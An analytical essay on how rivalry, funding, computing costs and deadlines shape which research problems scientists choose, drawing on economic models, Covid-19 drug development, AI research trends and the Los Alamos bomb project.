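Competing researchers also have a reason to keep their failed attempts secret. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) contrasts two episodes in mathematics. When Timothy Gowers invited other mathematicians to work on a hard problem openly on his blog, 27 contributed more than 800 comments, including many false starts, and solved a more general version in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published old work every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing.

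These stories illustrate the idea but can't test it, because the two problems were so different. Akcigit and Liu base their argument on a model in which two firms begin on a risky line of research, which may lead to a large prize or a dead end, and can switch to a safe line with a smaller prize. Successes are public, but neither firm can see what the other is working on or whether it has failed. A firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe line without announcing it, because an announcement would bring its rival there too. The rival therefore keeps working on the dead end.

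Secrecy can also lead firms to give up too early. For example, a risky line of research might have an even chance of being good and be worth 100 if it is, while a safe line is worth 25. If failures were public, a rival's silence would mean only that it was still looking. When failures are secret, silence might also mean that the rival has hit a dead end and left. If the rival has had enough time for a 75 percent chance of reaching an answer, its silence lowers the chance that the line is good from 50 percent to 20, because it would probably have announced a success by now. The risky line's expected value is then only 20, so the firm may switch to the safe line even if the risky one is good. In the model, the less productive firm always leaves first.

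Akcigit and Liu suggest that a third party could collect fees from both firms and use them to pay whoever reports a dead end. In their model, this would remove the reason for secrecy. A real scheme would also have to check that the reported failures were genuine and that the firm hadn't done the experiment badly.

The expectation of later rivals can also discourage research on technologies that aren't yet in demand. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considers work on a technology that people don't use yet but may want in the future, such as electric cars when nearly everybody drives on petrol. An inventor who improves the current technology can sell the improvement immediately. One who improves the future technology has to wait until people want it, and by then somebody else may well have made something better. The more likely that is, the less time she will spend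 on the future technology. Society loses out because later inventors could have built on her work even if she earned nothing from it.

Acemoglu sees differences among researchers as a partial remedy. In his model, some will work on the neglected technology because they are better at it, enjoy it, or believe the change will come sooner than others expect.

### Drug companies in the first months of Covid-19

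The 2022 paper by Bryan and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure how much rivalry distorts the choice of projects. They treated vaccines as the slow, valuable project and other drugs as the quick one. In a commercial database of drug development, they found 347 Covid-19 projects that companies had begun by mid-June 2020, including 81 vaccines. They excluded later projects because governments began introducing large vaccine subsidies in late May, which would have obscured the effect of competition.

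The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. Vaccines made up 46 percent of the projects begun before that date and 19 percent of those begun afterward. The rate of new vaccine projects hardly changed, while the number of projects on other drugs rose steeply, especially on drugs that already existed for other diseases. Many of those who started later had little experience with vaccines, but that explains only part of the shift. Among projects from companies that had worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease, the share that were vaccines fell from 76 percent (19 of 25) to 51 percent (28 of 55).

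This pattern could have arisen because companies were avoiding competition in slow projects, or because they saw hospitals filling and decided that patients needed a treatment by summer. The companies best placed to make a vaccine may also have started first, leaving fewer to enter later. The raw figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bryan and colleagues therefore built a model of the companies' choices. Companies enter one at a time, see how many others are working on each kind of project, and form expectations about who will come later. Each picks a vaccine or another drug and has to stay with it. The researchers based the odds of success on the past record of drugs for infectious diseases, in which vaccines took longer. They inferred the value of a vaccine from the companies' behaviour, reasoning that companies would choose a slow and crowded project only if they expected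 a large reward. They estimated that a vaccine was worth about 41 times as much to its maker as another drug, with a wide margin of error.

They then calculated what a planner would have done with the same companies. The planner counts the whole benefit to society. They put this at 2.7 times what an inventor earns, a ratio from a 1998 estimate by the economist Michael Kremer.

| Scenario | Companies on vaccines | Companies on other drugs |
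|---|---|---|
| Companies' actual incentives | 81 | 266 |
| A planner decides | 140 | 207 |
| Companies earn the full social benefit | 134 | 213 |
| They earn it, and early entrants expect the later rush of rivals | 108 | 239 |
| They earn it, and late entrants expect few further rivals | 166 | 181 |

The planner would have assigned 74 percent more companies to vaccines. A parallel analysis found that 17 percent more companies would have worked on novel compounds instead of existing drugs.

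Most of the headline 74 percent has little to do with racing. Companies neglected vaccines mainly because they bore all the costs but could keep only part of the benefit. If they could keep all of it, 134 would choose vaccines in the model, so racing accounts for only about 6 of the 60 missing companies. For novel compounds, racing accounts for more, about a third of the gap. If an invention had been worth no more to society than to its maker, the planner's choice would have differed from the companies' by less than one vaccine project.

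Expectations about rivals made a larger difference. If the companies that started early had foreseen how many others would follow, and had earned the full benefit of their inventions, only 108 companies would have worked on vaccines. In this model, a perceived race can change which problems companies choose before most of their rivals arrive. But when late entrants expected little competition, 166 companies chose vaccines, more than the planner wanted.

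All of these results depend on strong assumptions, and Bryan and colleagues say the estimates need caution. In their main version, the race ends with the first successful vaccine or treatment, although doctors wanted both. In another version, where a second invention keeps half its value, the planner's increase in vaccine companies falls to 67 percent, and racing accounts for about 14 percent of the gap. They also assume that companies care only about profit. If some chose vaccines from a sense of duty, or to prove a new technology, the estimates of expected earnings would wrongly include the effect of those motives.

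Bryan and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one in which each company behaved as if it had no competitors. The simpler model fitted the data worse, with an average squared error 2.6 times as large, which gives some support to the idea that companies thought about their rivals. Both models could still be missing something important.

Some evidence also comes from Bryan and colleagues, who followed 65 science-based start-ups that received advice on Covid-19 businesses in 2020. A former head of a government health body called one company's vaccine approach "so far superior" to its competitors'. But by August, half a dozen advisers had told the company that the field was too crowded for it to succeed, and they eventually suggested that it stop working on Covid-19 or license its technology to somebody further ahead. A few start-ups are not enough to show how common this was, but this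 company's experience is close to what the model describes.

The vaccines still arrived quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech reported the results of their large trial on 9 November 2020, 343 days after the date that Bryan and colleagues use for the start of the pandemic. But governments had by then spent heavily on vaccines, so this speed doesn't show that the market would have managed alone. It also doesn't show that more companies wouldn't have helped. At the model's odds, 81 companies all starting at once would take about 222 days on average to produce a first vaccine, while 140 would take about 128, roughly three months less.

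The reply is stronger if it focuses on the extra companies' inexperience. In the model, inexperienced companies pay more to begin a vaccine but are then as likely to succeed as experienced ones. About three-quarters of the companies that the planner moves to vaccines are inexperienced. If they were in fact much less likely to succeed, most of those three months would disappear.

Bryan and colleagues conclude that governments should reward difficult projects directly, because a larger reward for any Covid-19 invention would still leave some companies racing to make the easy ones. In their calculations, subsidising companies that started work on vaccines cost less than half as much as promising a large enough payment to whoever made the first one. Rewarding difficult projects directly requires officials to know in advance which one is valuable, which was fairly easy with vaccines but is the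 hardest part in many fields.

### What longer deadlines do

Time pressure could narrow research even without a rival. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding without strong results in time. The method worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

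Few scientists would take that risk. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied what happens when a funder makes failure less damaging. They looked at investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a rich American medical charity. HHMI appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who are not renewed get two more years of funding. The usual NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

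HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the investigators on characteristics that HHMI considers, and looked at how each scientist's work changed over time.

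The HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Their work also moved in new directions. Their papers used newer keywords, changed keywords more after the appointment, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that they were taking more risks. But the investigators published 39 percent more papers overall, so the share of these poorly cited papers stayed about the same. The rise in the share of very successful papers and the new keywords are better evidence of exploration.

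The main difficulty is that HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. It may have chosen people who were about to do their best work, though such a group probably wouldn't have produced so many extra flops. The appointment also brought money, prestige, good students and regular meetings with other excellent scientists, and the study can't fully separate their effects from that of the longer deadline. Nintil, a blog that covers science policy, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work as well beyond a small elite.

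HHMI also did not remove competition. Its investigators still wanted to publish first, and their second review was much stricter than their first. The study is evidence that patient funding is associated with more exploration among very good biologists. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, since a scientist with seven years of secure funding may still be racing other laboratories.

### When these models would fit AI research

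Hopenhayn and Squintani's model would fit AI if good researchers were scarce and companies often duplicated one another's work. Good researchers could plausibly be scarce over a year or two, since training them takes time. Duplication is harder to judge. Five companies that train similar AI models repeat much of one another's research, but their customers may benefit from lower prices and a choice of products. The model would apply better to five teams trying to prove the same theorem, because the fifth proof usually adds little.

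Bryan and Lemus's model applies only if a quick result reduces the reward for a slower, better one. For example, a quick method might stop a model from giving dangerous answers in tests, while finding out why it gives them would take a much longer project. If managers think the quick method is good enough, they may stop funding the longer project, and researchers who expect this will avoid starting it. The argument fails if people remain just as interested in the cause, or if the quick method gives the slower project better tools.

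Secret dead ends would matter if AI companies rarely learned of one another's failures. Companies that hide successful methods from rivals have even less reason to publish unsuccessful ones. But researchers who change employers may tell their new colleagues what their old teams tried without success. Akcigit and Liu's model also assumes that successes are public. An AI company can release a better AI model without explaining how it was made, so rivals learn that something worked but not what it was.

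Acemoglu's argument would apply to alternatives to today's AI models if researchers expected someone else to overtake their work before anyone wanted to use it. The HHMI findings would carry over if AI researchers avoided uncertain projects because they had to show results soon. A university group with a three-year grant might face that pressure without a serious rival, and a company team with a rival might still have secure funding for several years.

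The Covid-19 estimates also suggest checking whether neglected AI research would be neglected even without a race. A company that learns how to prevent a serious accident protects many people who will never pay it, so it may do too little of that work even if it has no competitors.

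## The view that money, computing power and fashion matter more than rivalry

Since 2012 much AI research has converged on deep learning, which trains networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in large amounts of data. Critics of racing attribute this to rivalry, but researchers also choose problems that they can afford to study, that a funder will pay for and that reviewers will accept. Those pressures might have narrowed the field even if nobody had been in a hurry.

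### Who can afford the experiments

The main ideas of deep learning are decades old, but few researchers could make them work at scale before the 2010s. In 2012 the winners of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, trained their network on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. Their success made the method popular very quickly and AI research expensive. The computing power used in the largest experiments had been doubling about every two years, but it then began to double every 3.4 months.

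In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) asked which institutions gained from the rise of deep learning. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI, on subjects such as software engineering, to estimate how much each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. By this estimate, large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

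Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the gap to computing power. The companies wrote about deep learning more than the universities did, and some of their experiments cost more than most departments could afford. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, cost $35 million by one estimate, while the large robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University had an annual budget of $90 million. Companies also hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count that Ahmed and Wahed cite. The effects of computing power and hiring are hard to separate, since some of those professors probably left to get access to the computers.

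The gap later became much wider for the largest models. In a 2023 article in *Science*, the same two researchers and Neil Thompson reported that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021.

A doctoral student who can't afford to train a large model has to study something else, whether or not the people who can afford it are competing. Cost alone can therefore change which problems researchers choose, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the field. Poorer departments might even keep research varied by working on problems that don't need large models, provided that someone will publish the results.

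### The hardware lottery

Computing power also favours some ideas over others. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is the obvious example, because its calculations happened to suit graphics processors.

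A small early advantage can then grow, even if no laboratory fears a rival. Suppose two methods are equally promising, but the available chips run one of them ten times faster. A laboratory can try ten times as many versions of the fast method for the same money, so it finds ways to improve that method first. Companies see the improvements and design their next chips for that method, and students learn it because that's where the jobs are. After a few years the slow method looks like a bad idea, although hardly anybody has tested it properly.

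We can't judge from the lottery whether the losing ideas were any good. Deep learning won contests because it worked, and it is often sensible for researchers to move to a method that works, but the field may later need what it has neglected. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point to AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique for looking ahead through possible moves. If everyone had given up tree search, one of the two techniques AlphaGo combined would have been missing.

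### When the topics narrowed

The timing of the narrowing offers a rough test of the rival explanations. Competition between AI companies became much more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If that competition is the main cause, research topics should have narrowed faster from about 2023.

Klinger and his colleagues started with 1.84 million papers from an archive where researchers post work before peer review. They picked out the AI papers up to August 2020 and used software to sort the words of the abstracts into several hundred topics. Two of their three measures of diversity are higher when papers are spread evenly over many topics, and one of those is also higher when the topics seldom appear together. Both measures rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The third does not depend on how many papers each topic has, and its results were less consistent.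 Overall, the study found that diversity stalled, with some signs of decline, while the number of papers grew rapidly.

It also found that papers with a company author covered a narrower range of subjects than other papers on every measure. The companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and faster hardware, while academics did more on health, law and ethics. But the institutions with the narrowest research included rich universities, such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single institutions are imprecise, but if they are right, an institution can do narrow research without having a commercial rival. These universities also work closely with companies, though, and may have picked up their interests.

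Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, date the change earlier. They sorted 494,311 papers published in AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics and measured how unequal the topics were in size. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, which they tentatively attribute to deep learning. Klinger and colleagues instead found that diversity rose between 2012 and 2017. One possible reason for the conflict is that the archive held few AI papers before 2012 and may have become more varied simply because new kinds of researchers began to use it. Established journals and conferences are less likely to have this problem.

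Neither study covers the period after ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025, including about 440,000 in computer science. For each year, they measured how much the vocabularies of random pairs of papers overlapped. The average overlap hardly changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate, beginning well before 2022, and if anything the trend has slowed slightly since 2021.

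This is the best evidence for the view that AI research would have narrowed anyway, because the trend did not visibly change during the fiercest years of the commercial race. But the data cover all of computer science, so a change within AI could disappear in the average. Papers can also look alike for reasons unrelated to their topics. In medicine and biology, Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent narrowing to standard passages about licences and authors' roles. Computer scientists adopted a more uniform layout over the same decade, which may account for some of the similarity in their papers, although the most common terms in those papers point to deep learning and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Finally, companies were already competing over AI before 2022, so the steady trend could still reflect steady competition.

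Fashion can move much faster within one part of the field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The number rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Across five publication venues, the topic overtook reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, in 2024, but it still made up only about 7 percent of the 19,800 papers in 2025. The counts are based on key phrases that software extracted from the papers, so a researcher who still works on translation but now uses a language model to do it may seem to have switched to a different problem.

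### What researchers feel pressed to do

Trends in research topics can't show why researchers chose those topics. Surveys and interviews can provide better evidence, but only a few have covered the pressures on problem choice, and each recorded a different pressure.

The largest study, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 457 software engineering researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 58 percent said they felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers. The reasons, which were part of the question's wording, were staying relevant, making progress in the field or securing funding. One respondent wrote that in a project proposal "you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant".

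The survey question mentions funding but not rivals, which fits the third view. But people can worry about staying relevant because others are getting ahead, and the question groups all its reasons together, so the answers don't show which one applied. The question also asked how respondents felt rather than what they did. Some of the 58 percent may have changed their research, while others may only have added a sentence to a grant application. The survey's main charts show only respondents who already used generative AI in their research, and those who avoid it may feel differently.

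The cost of computing can affect which ideas get published when reviewers expect expensive comparisons. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, about leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by their scores. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models. One described reviewers asking why a paper had not used a larger model, which the researcher could not afford. A department can therefore choose a cheap problem and still fail to publish because it can't afford the comparison.

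The researchers in privacy and in human-computer interaction felt no such pressure. Reviewers in privacy look for proofs, and those in human-computer interaction accept that a paper's models may be out of date by the time it appears. Everyone interviewed worked during the same commercial race, so the difference probably comes from the customs of their fields, though eight interviews are only weak evidence for that. The pressure also doesn't always draw people to popular topics. One of the language researchers looked for small areas where the leading models did badly, to avoid competing on the usual tests.

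A demand for the best score differs from the fear of being scooped, which makes researchers hurry to finish before a rival. An author facing these reviewers has to match a published score even if the people who achieved it have long since moved on to something else, and finishing a month sooner may not help.

Grant deadlines make researchers hurry even when they have no rival. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022 for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). All ten worked on fairness, or keeping AI from treating groups of people unjustly, and their funding came through projects lasting three to five years. Towards the end of a project, they favoured problems that took less effort and postponed or dropped those they did not need to solve to finish it. Studies with a system's intended users often suffered.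 One researcher who wanted to know how users saw an algorithm his team was designing asked his colleagues instead, which saved the trouble of finding users.

The interviews also show ordinary influences on problem choice, such as staffing and fashion. Several laboratory heads looked for projects that would keep their staff employed, then shaped the work to suit the skills of the people they already had. One early contributor complained that when a few ideas become "over-hyped", many people jump on them to publish and not to do anything useful. Most of the ten interviewees belonged to the same European project, so they may share habits that other researchers don't. The interviews also had no comparison group with longer grants. The study of Howard Hughes investigators had one, and its results support the same conclusion.

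### Forman and Kevles on military money

Historians made a version of this argument long before deep learning. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman claimed that military money had redirected American physics after 1945. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for much of the research. In Forman's account, physicists turned towards the techniques and devices these patrons wanted, while still believing they were following their own curiosity.

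For example, Charles Townes and his students built the first maser, the forerunner of the laser, at Columbia University in a laboratory that the armed forces supported. The idea came to him one morning in Washington, before a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. Nobody ordered him to invent a maser, and he won a Nobel Prize for the work, which was fundamental physics. But if the Navy had not been interested in radio waves, he might well have been thinking about something else that morning.

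Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that there was no undistorted physics to compare with the physics that the military funded. Saying that military money pushed physics off course requires knowing the course it would otherwise have taken, and physics has never developed apart from the institutions that pay for it. Before the war these included universities, foundations and industry, all with their own purposes. Kevles's objection goes further than the usual complaint that nobody can observe the alternative, because other patrons would have shaped physics even without the Pentagon.

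Kevles seems right to object to the word "distortion", but much of Forman's claim holds without it. One can ask whether physicists would have chosen different problems under a different patron without calling either set of problems pure. The same is true of AI. It had no pure early period to serve as a standard, since the American military paid for much of its early research, so the useful comparison is between one source of money and another. Whether the resulting research is worse is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one thinks the research is for.

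### Rivalry may have paid for the computers

Forman's example also supports those who emphasize rivalry. The American military spent so much on physics largely because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so anyone who says that money rather than rivalry changed physics leaves out why the money was spent. People who blame racing can make the same argument about AI, since companies buy chips and hire professors partly because they fear that a competitor will do it first. Klinger and colleagues themselves treat hardware lotteries and races as causes that work together.

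A study could easily miss rivalry's influence when rivalry leads a company to buy more chips. Suppose a company would buy 10,000 chips and put 20 researchers on large models if it had no rivals, but buys 30,000 chips and puts 60 researchers on them when a rival appears. A study that compares only companies with 30,000 chips might find that those with fierce rivals and those without make the same choices, and conclude that computing power explains everything. But 40 of this company's 60 researchers are working on large models because of the rival.

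This reply explains some periods better than others. It can't explain how the hardware lottery began, because the early graphics processors were made for video games. A company without competitors would also buy many chips if it expected customers to pay for the results. The reply is more convincing about the scale and timing of later spending, since a company that feared no competitors could wait for chips to get cheaper.

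Better evidence would come from changing researchers' access to computing power without changing the rivalry they face. Ahmed and Wahed mention proposals for a national research cloud, which would give universities computing power at public expense. If such a programme had more good applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would face the same rivals, so any difference in the problems they later studied would come from the computing power.

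The reverse test would look at what happens when a rival unexpectedly announces a result. Managers need time to change budgets and order chips, so if the teams closest to the rival's result change their plans within a few weeks while other teams in the same company carry on, rivalry is the likelier cause. Only the companies have the records for this. Outsiders could attempt a cruder test using American limits on the export of advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022 and made computing power scarcer for Chinese researchers while rivalry between the two countries was growing. If rivalry matters most, Chinese researchers should have kept working on large models as far as they could, but if computing power matters most, those with the fewest chips should have moved to problems that need less of it.

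The simplest way to improve the surveys would be to ask researchers which problem they last dropped and whether they dropped it because of a rival, a reviewer, a deadline or the price of computers.

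## Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945: how urgency shaped the work and why it went on

In July 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, dropped the project on which they had spent most of their first year, because they had measured a sample of plutonium and found that the weapon could not work. Within weeks much of the laboratory was working on a harder design. They tested it in the New Mexico desert a year later, after Germany, the rival they had set out to beat, had surrendered.

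People in AI cite this history as an example of what researchers can do in a hurry and of how hard they find it to stop. The records show fairly well how the work changed in 1944, but the evidence on why it went on after the race with Germany ended is weaker, because most of it is what people remembered decades later.

### The gun and the implosion

In an atomic bomb, a neutron splits an atom of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to grow. The designers had to keep the metal in a harmless form until the last moment, then change it faster than the reaction could blow it apart.

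When the laboratory opened in April 1943, its scientists knew of two ways to make the metal in a bomb sustain a chain reaction. Robert Serber covered both in his introductory lectures that month, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of metal down a barrel into another, and the combined mass is large enough to sustain the reaction. In the implosion design, explosives surrounding a ball of metal compress it until it is dense enough to do the same.

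The gun design looked far easier than implosion. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021) reports that work began at once on Thin Man, a plutonium gun 17 feet long. Implosion began as a side project. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) recounts that the physicist Seth Neddermeyer started a small programme of implosion experiments in the first year. The laboratory's leaders began to take the idea more seriously only after the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it in late 1943.

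The gun's weakness was its slowness. Some heavy atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. If one of those neutrons starts the reaction while the two pieces are still coming together, the bomb blows itself apart with little force. The designers understood this danger by 1943, as *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains, but they did not yet have plutonium made in a reactor. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 they wanted absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Each gram of plutonium-240 emits 920 neutrons a second, so fifty grams would emit one about every 22 microseconds. No gun could bring the pieces together that quickly, but an implosion takes only microseconds.

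The first reactor plutonium reached Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in April 1944. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that Emilio Segrè's group found its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as expected. That left either implosion or a vastly larger and faster gun, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021). In July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. It kept the gun design for uranium, which emits far fewer stray neutrons, and the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

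J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, then reorganised the laboratory around implosion. James Conant, chairman of the national committee for defence research, had suggested that he bring in George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who knew explosives, and by mid-August Kistiakowsky was organising a new explosives division. The change also affected the chemists and metallurgists who worked on plutonium. Impurities in plutonium produce stray neutrons too, so the gun had needed extremely pure metal, and the chemists had worked mainly on purification. An implosion is fast enough to tolerate more impurity. *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) describes how the chemists and metallurgists abruptly had to learn to make plutonium into precise, stable shapes instead.

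Kyle Myers found that biomedical scientists were very expensive to move to another subject, but Oppenheimer moved hundreds of people in a few weeks. He could do that partly because they already worked for him, didn't have to publish or win the next grant, and agreed on what the work was for. A few carried on with something else. In a 1989 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, the physicist recalled that Edward Teller, in the office next to his, worked with Stanislaw Ulam on the hydrogen bomb, which had no chance of being ready for the war.

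The government's investment in plutonium is enough to explain the turn to implosion, even without fear of Germany. It had built huge reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium, and without implosion it would have had no weapon that could use it. The deadline explains how fast the designers worked better than it explains why they turned to implosion. Enough plutonium for a bomb would be ready by the middle of 1945, and they wanted to be ready by then.

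### Trial, approximation and parallel attempts

*Critical Assembly*, a technical history of Los Alamos by Lillian Hoddeson and three other historians, argues that the deadline left physicists no time to understand a thing before building it, as they would usually try to do. The staff turned to methods more familiar to engineers. They tried many versions of a part and kept the one that worked, tested small models, and accepted rough calculations. When a single experiment could not give a reliable answer, they ran several different ones on the same question.

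Los Alamos needed more than one way to measure an implosion. Nobody could watch the metal collapse inside a shell of exploding charges, so some groups took X-ray pictures, others recorded magnetic signals, and others placed a radioactive source at the centre and measured how much of its radiation got out. Each method had serious faults, but the faults differed, so a result that several methods agreed on was probably right.

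The theorists took similar shortcuts. They could not solve the equations for an imploding sphere exactly, so they calculated the motion one small step at a time. Rudolf Peierls, who arrived with the British delegation in February 1944, suggested a method he had worked out for blast waves in air. The laboratory also ordered punched-card machines from IBM and had the Army find a technician who knew them. *Trinity by the Numbers* reports that the machines arrived before the technician did.

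The search for a detonator went the same way. Rubby Sherr, who told his story to Moseley (1995) for *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*, had to design the part that releases the first neutrons. His group drove out onto the mesa to try one design after another. In early 1945 Oppenheimer also accepted a cruder core for the bomb, a nearly solid ball of plutonium. A hollow shell promised a more efficient explosion, but the ball was less likely to fail if the explosives pushed unevenly.

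Not all of this was due to the deadline. People who work with explosives rely on trial and error in peacetime too, and there was no peacetime Los Alamos to compare with. The metallurgists offer a rough comparison. They would have to wait months for enough plutonium to make a weapon, and they planned to use the time after July 1944 to measure the metal's properties more systematically than before. So at least one group turned back to systematic study when the schedule allowed it, though it also had a practical reason to do so, since it did not yet know what shape the designers would ask for.

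Sylvain Lenfle, who studies how organisations manage innovation, examines the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that included Los Alamos, in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011). The project's managers built plants for three different ways of enriching uranium, one of which they added late. No single plant performed well enough, so they passed the output of one to the next. In the textbook version of parallel approaches, managers instead fund several solutions and pick the best one when they know more.

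Implosion fits the textbook version better, but as a second option it was little developed. Neddermeyer's experiments had given the laboratory a start and some people who knew the subject, yet by the spring of 1944 it still did not know much of what it needed for an implosion weapon. A larger programme in 1943 might have saved months, or it might have taken people from the gun, which everybody then had good reason to prefer.

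Because one sponsor paid for both designs, the implosion group did not have to beat the gun group to survive. When the gun design failed, the gun group's staff and equipment could move straight to implosion.

Scientists at Los Alamos still checked their work despite the hurry. Robert Wilson, who ran the experimental physics division, found mistakes in the laboratory's measurements, some of them very large, and called some of the data "a disgrace". *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, which takes this account from *Critical Assembly*, describes the plutonium measurements that followed as excellent. Haste may have caused the mistakes, but the experimenters also had only specks of material to work with at first.

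The scientists tested most where they were least sure, even when they were short of time. Their largest test was Trinity, on 16 July 1945, which used up a bomb's worth of scarce plutonium because too few people trusted the untried implosion design. Two months earlier the laboratory had exploded 100 tons of TNT just to test the recording instruments. The uranium gun bomb never had a full test, and its main parts left for the Pacific before Trinity, because hardly anybody doubted that it would work.

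They seem to have been less careful with themselves. Sherr remembered bouncing across the mesa with a basketball-sized ball of explosives in his lap. Rotblat survived a serious radiation accident while working in Wilson's group.

### Rabi and the radar laboratory

American physicists had other urgent work besides the bomb. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing radar, which the Allies were already using against aircraft and submarines. Many of the nuclear physicists Oppenheimer needed were working there.

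He asked Isidor Rabi, an associate director of the radar laboratory, to take the same post at Los Alamos. Rabi refused. In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Lamperti (2012) quotes him as saying, "I'm very serious about this war. We could lose it with insufficient radar." According to a memoir in Los Alamos Science (2003) by a physicist who arrived after the war, Rabi expected the bomb to come too late to matter. He also refused because his wife did not want to move and because pictures of a Japanese air raid on Shanghai had turned him against bombing. He did agree to visit Los Alamos as a consultant.

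Others accepted. Hans Bethe left radar to lead the theoretical division, with Victor Weisskopf as his deputy. Robert Bacher came too, although he had earlier said that many people at the radar laboratory thought it crazy to lose staff to "this fool's project". Sherr learned what Los Alamos was for from another physicist on the train there, and wanted to go back to radar. He told Moseley that he was a nuclear physicist, not an engineer, and didn't see how he could be useful in building bombs.

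Lamperti believes these moves must have lengthened the war against Germany to some extent. This is possible, but he gives no example of a radar set that came late because its designer had left, and the radar laboratory was large enough to replace many of the people it lost. Rabi was right about the timing in Europe, where Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity.

Rabi's decision was reasonable even if the bomb was worth building. He and Oppenheimer both believed the war was urgent, so a physicist could not choose between radar and the bomb on that basis. The choice depended on how likely each project was to matter in time. A small chance of preventing a German monopoly on atomic bombs could outweigh a near-certain improvement in radar, but only if the Germans might really succeed, and the recruits had almost no evidence about whether they would.

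Some of them also had little choice. George Reynolds, a graduate student at Princeton, wanted to clear landing beaches for the Navy. Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, wrote to Princeton asking for him by name, and Conant summoned him to Washington to press him further. Reynolds enlisted anyway, but the Navy cancelled his training and gave him four days to report to New Mexico.

### What the Allies knew about the German project

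American fears of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

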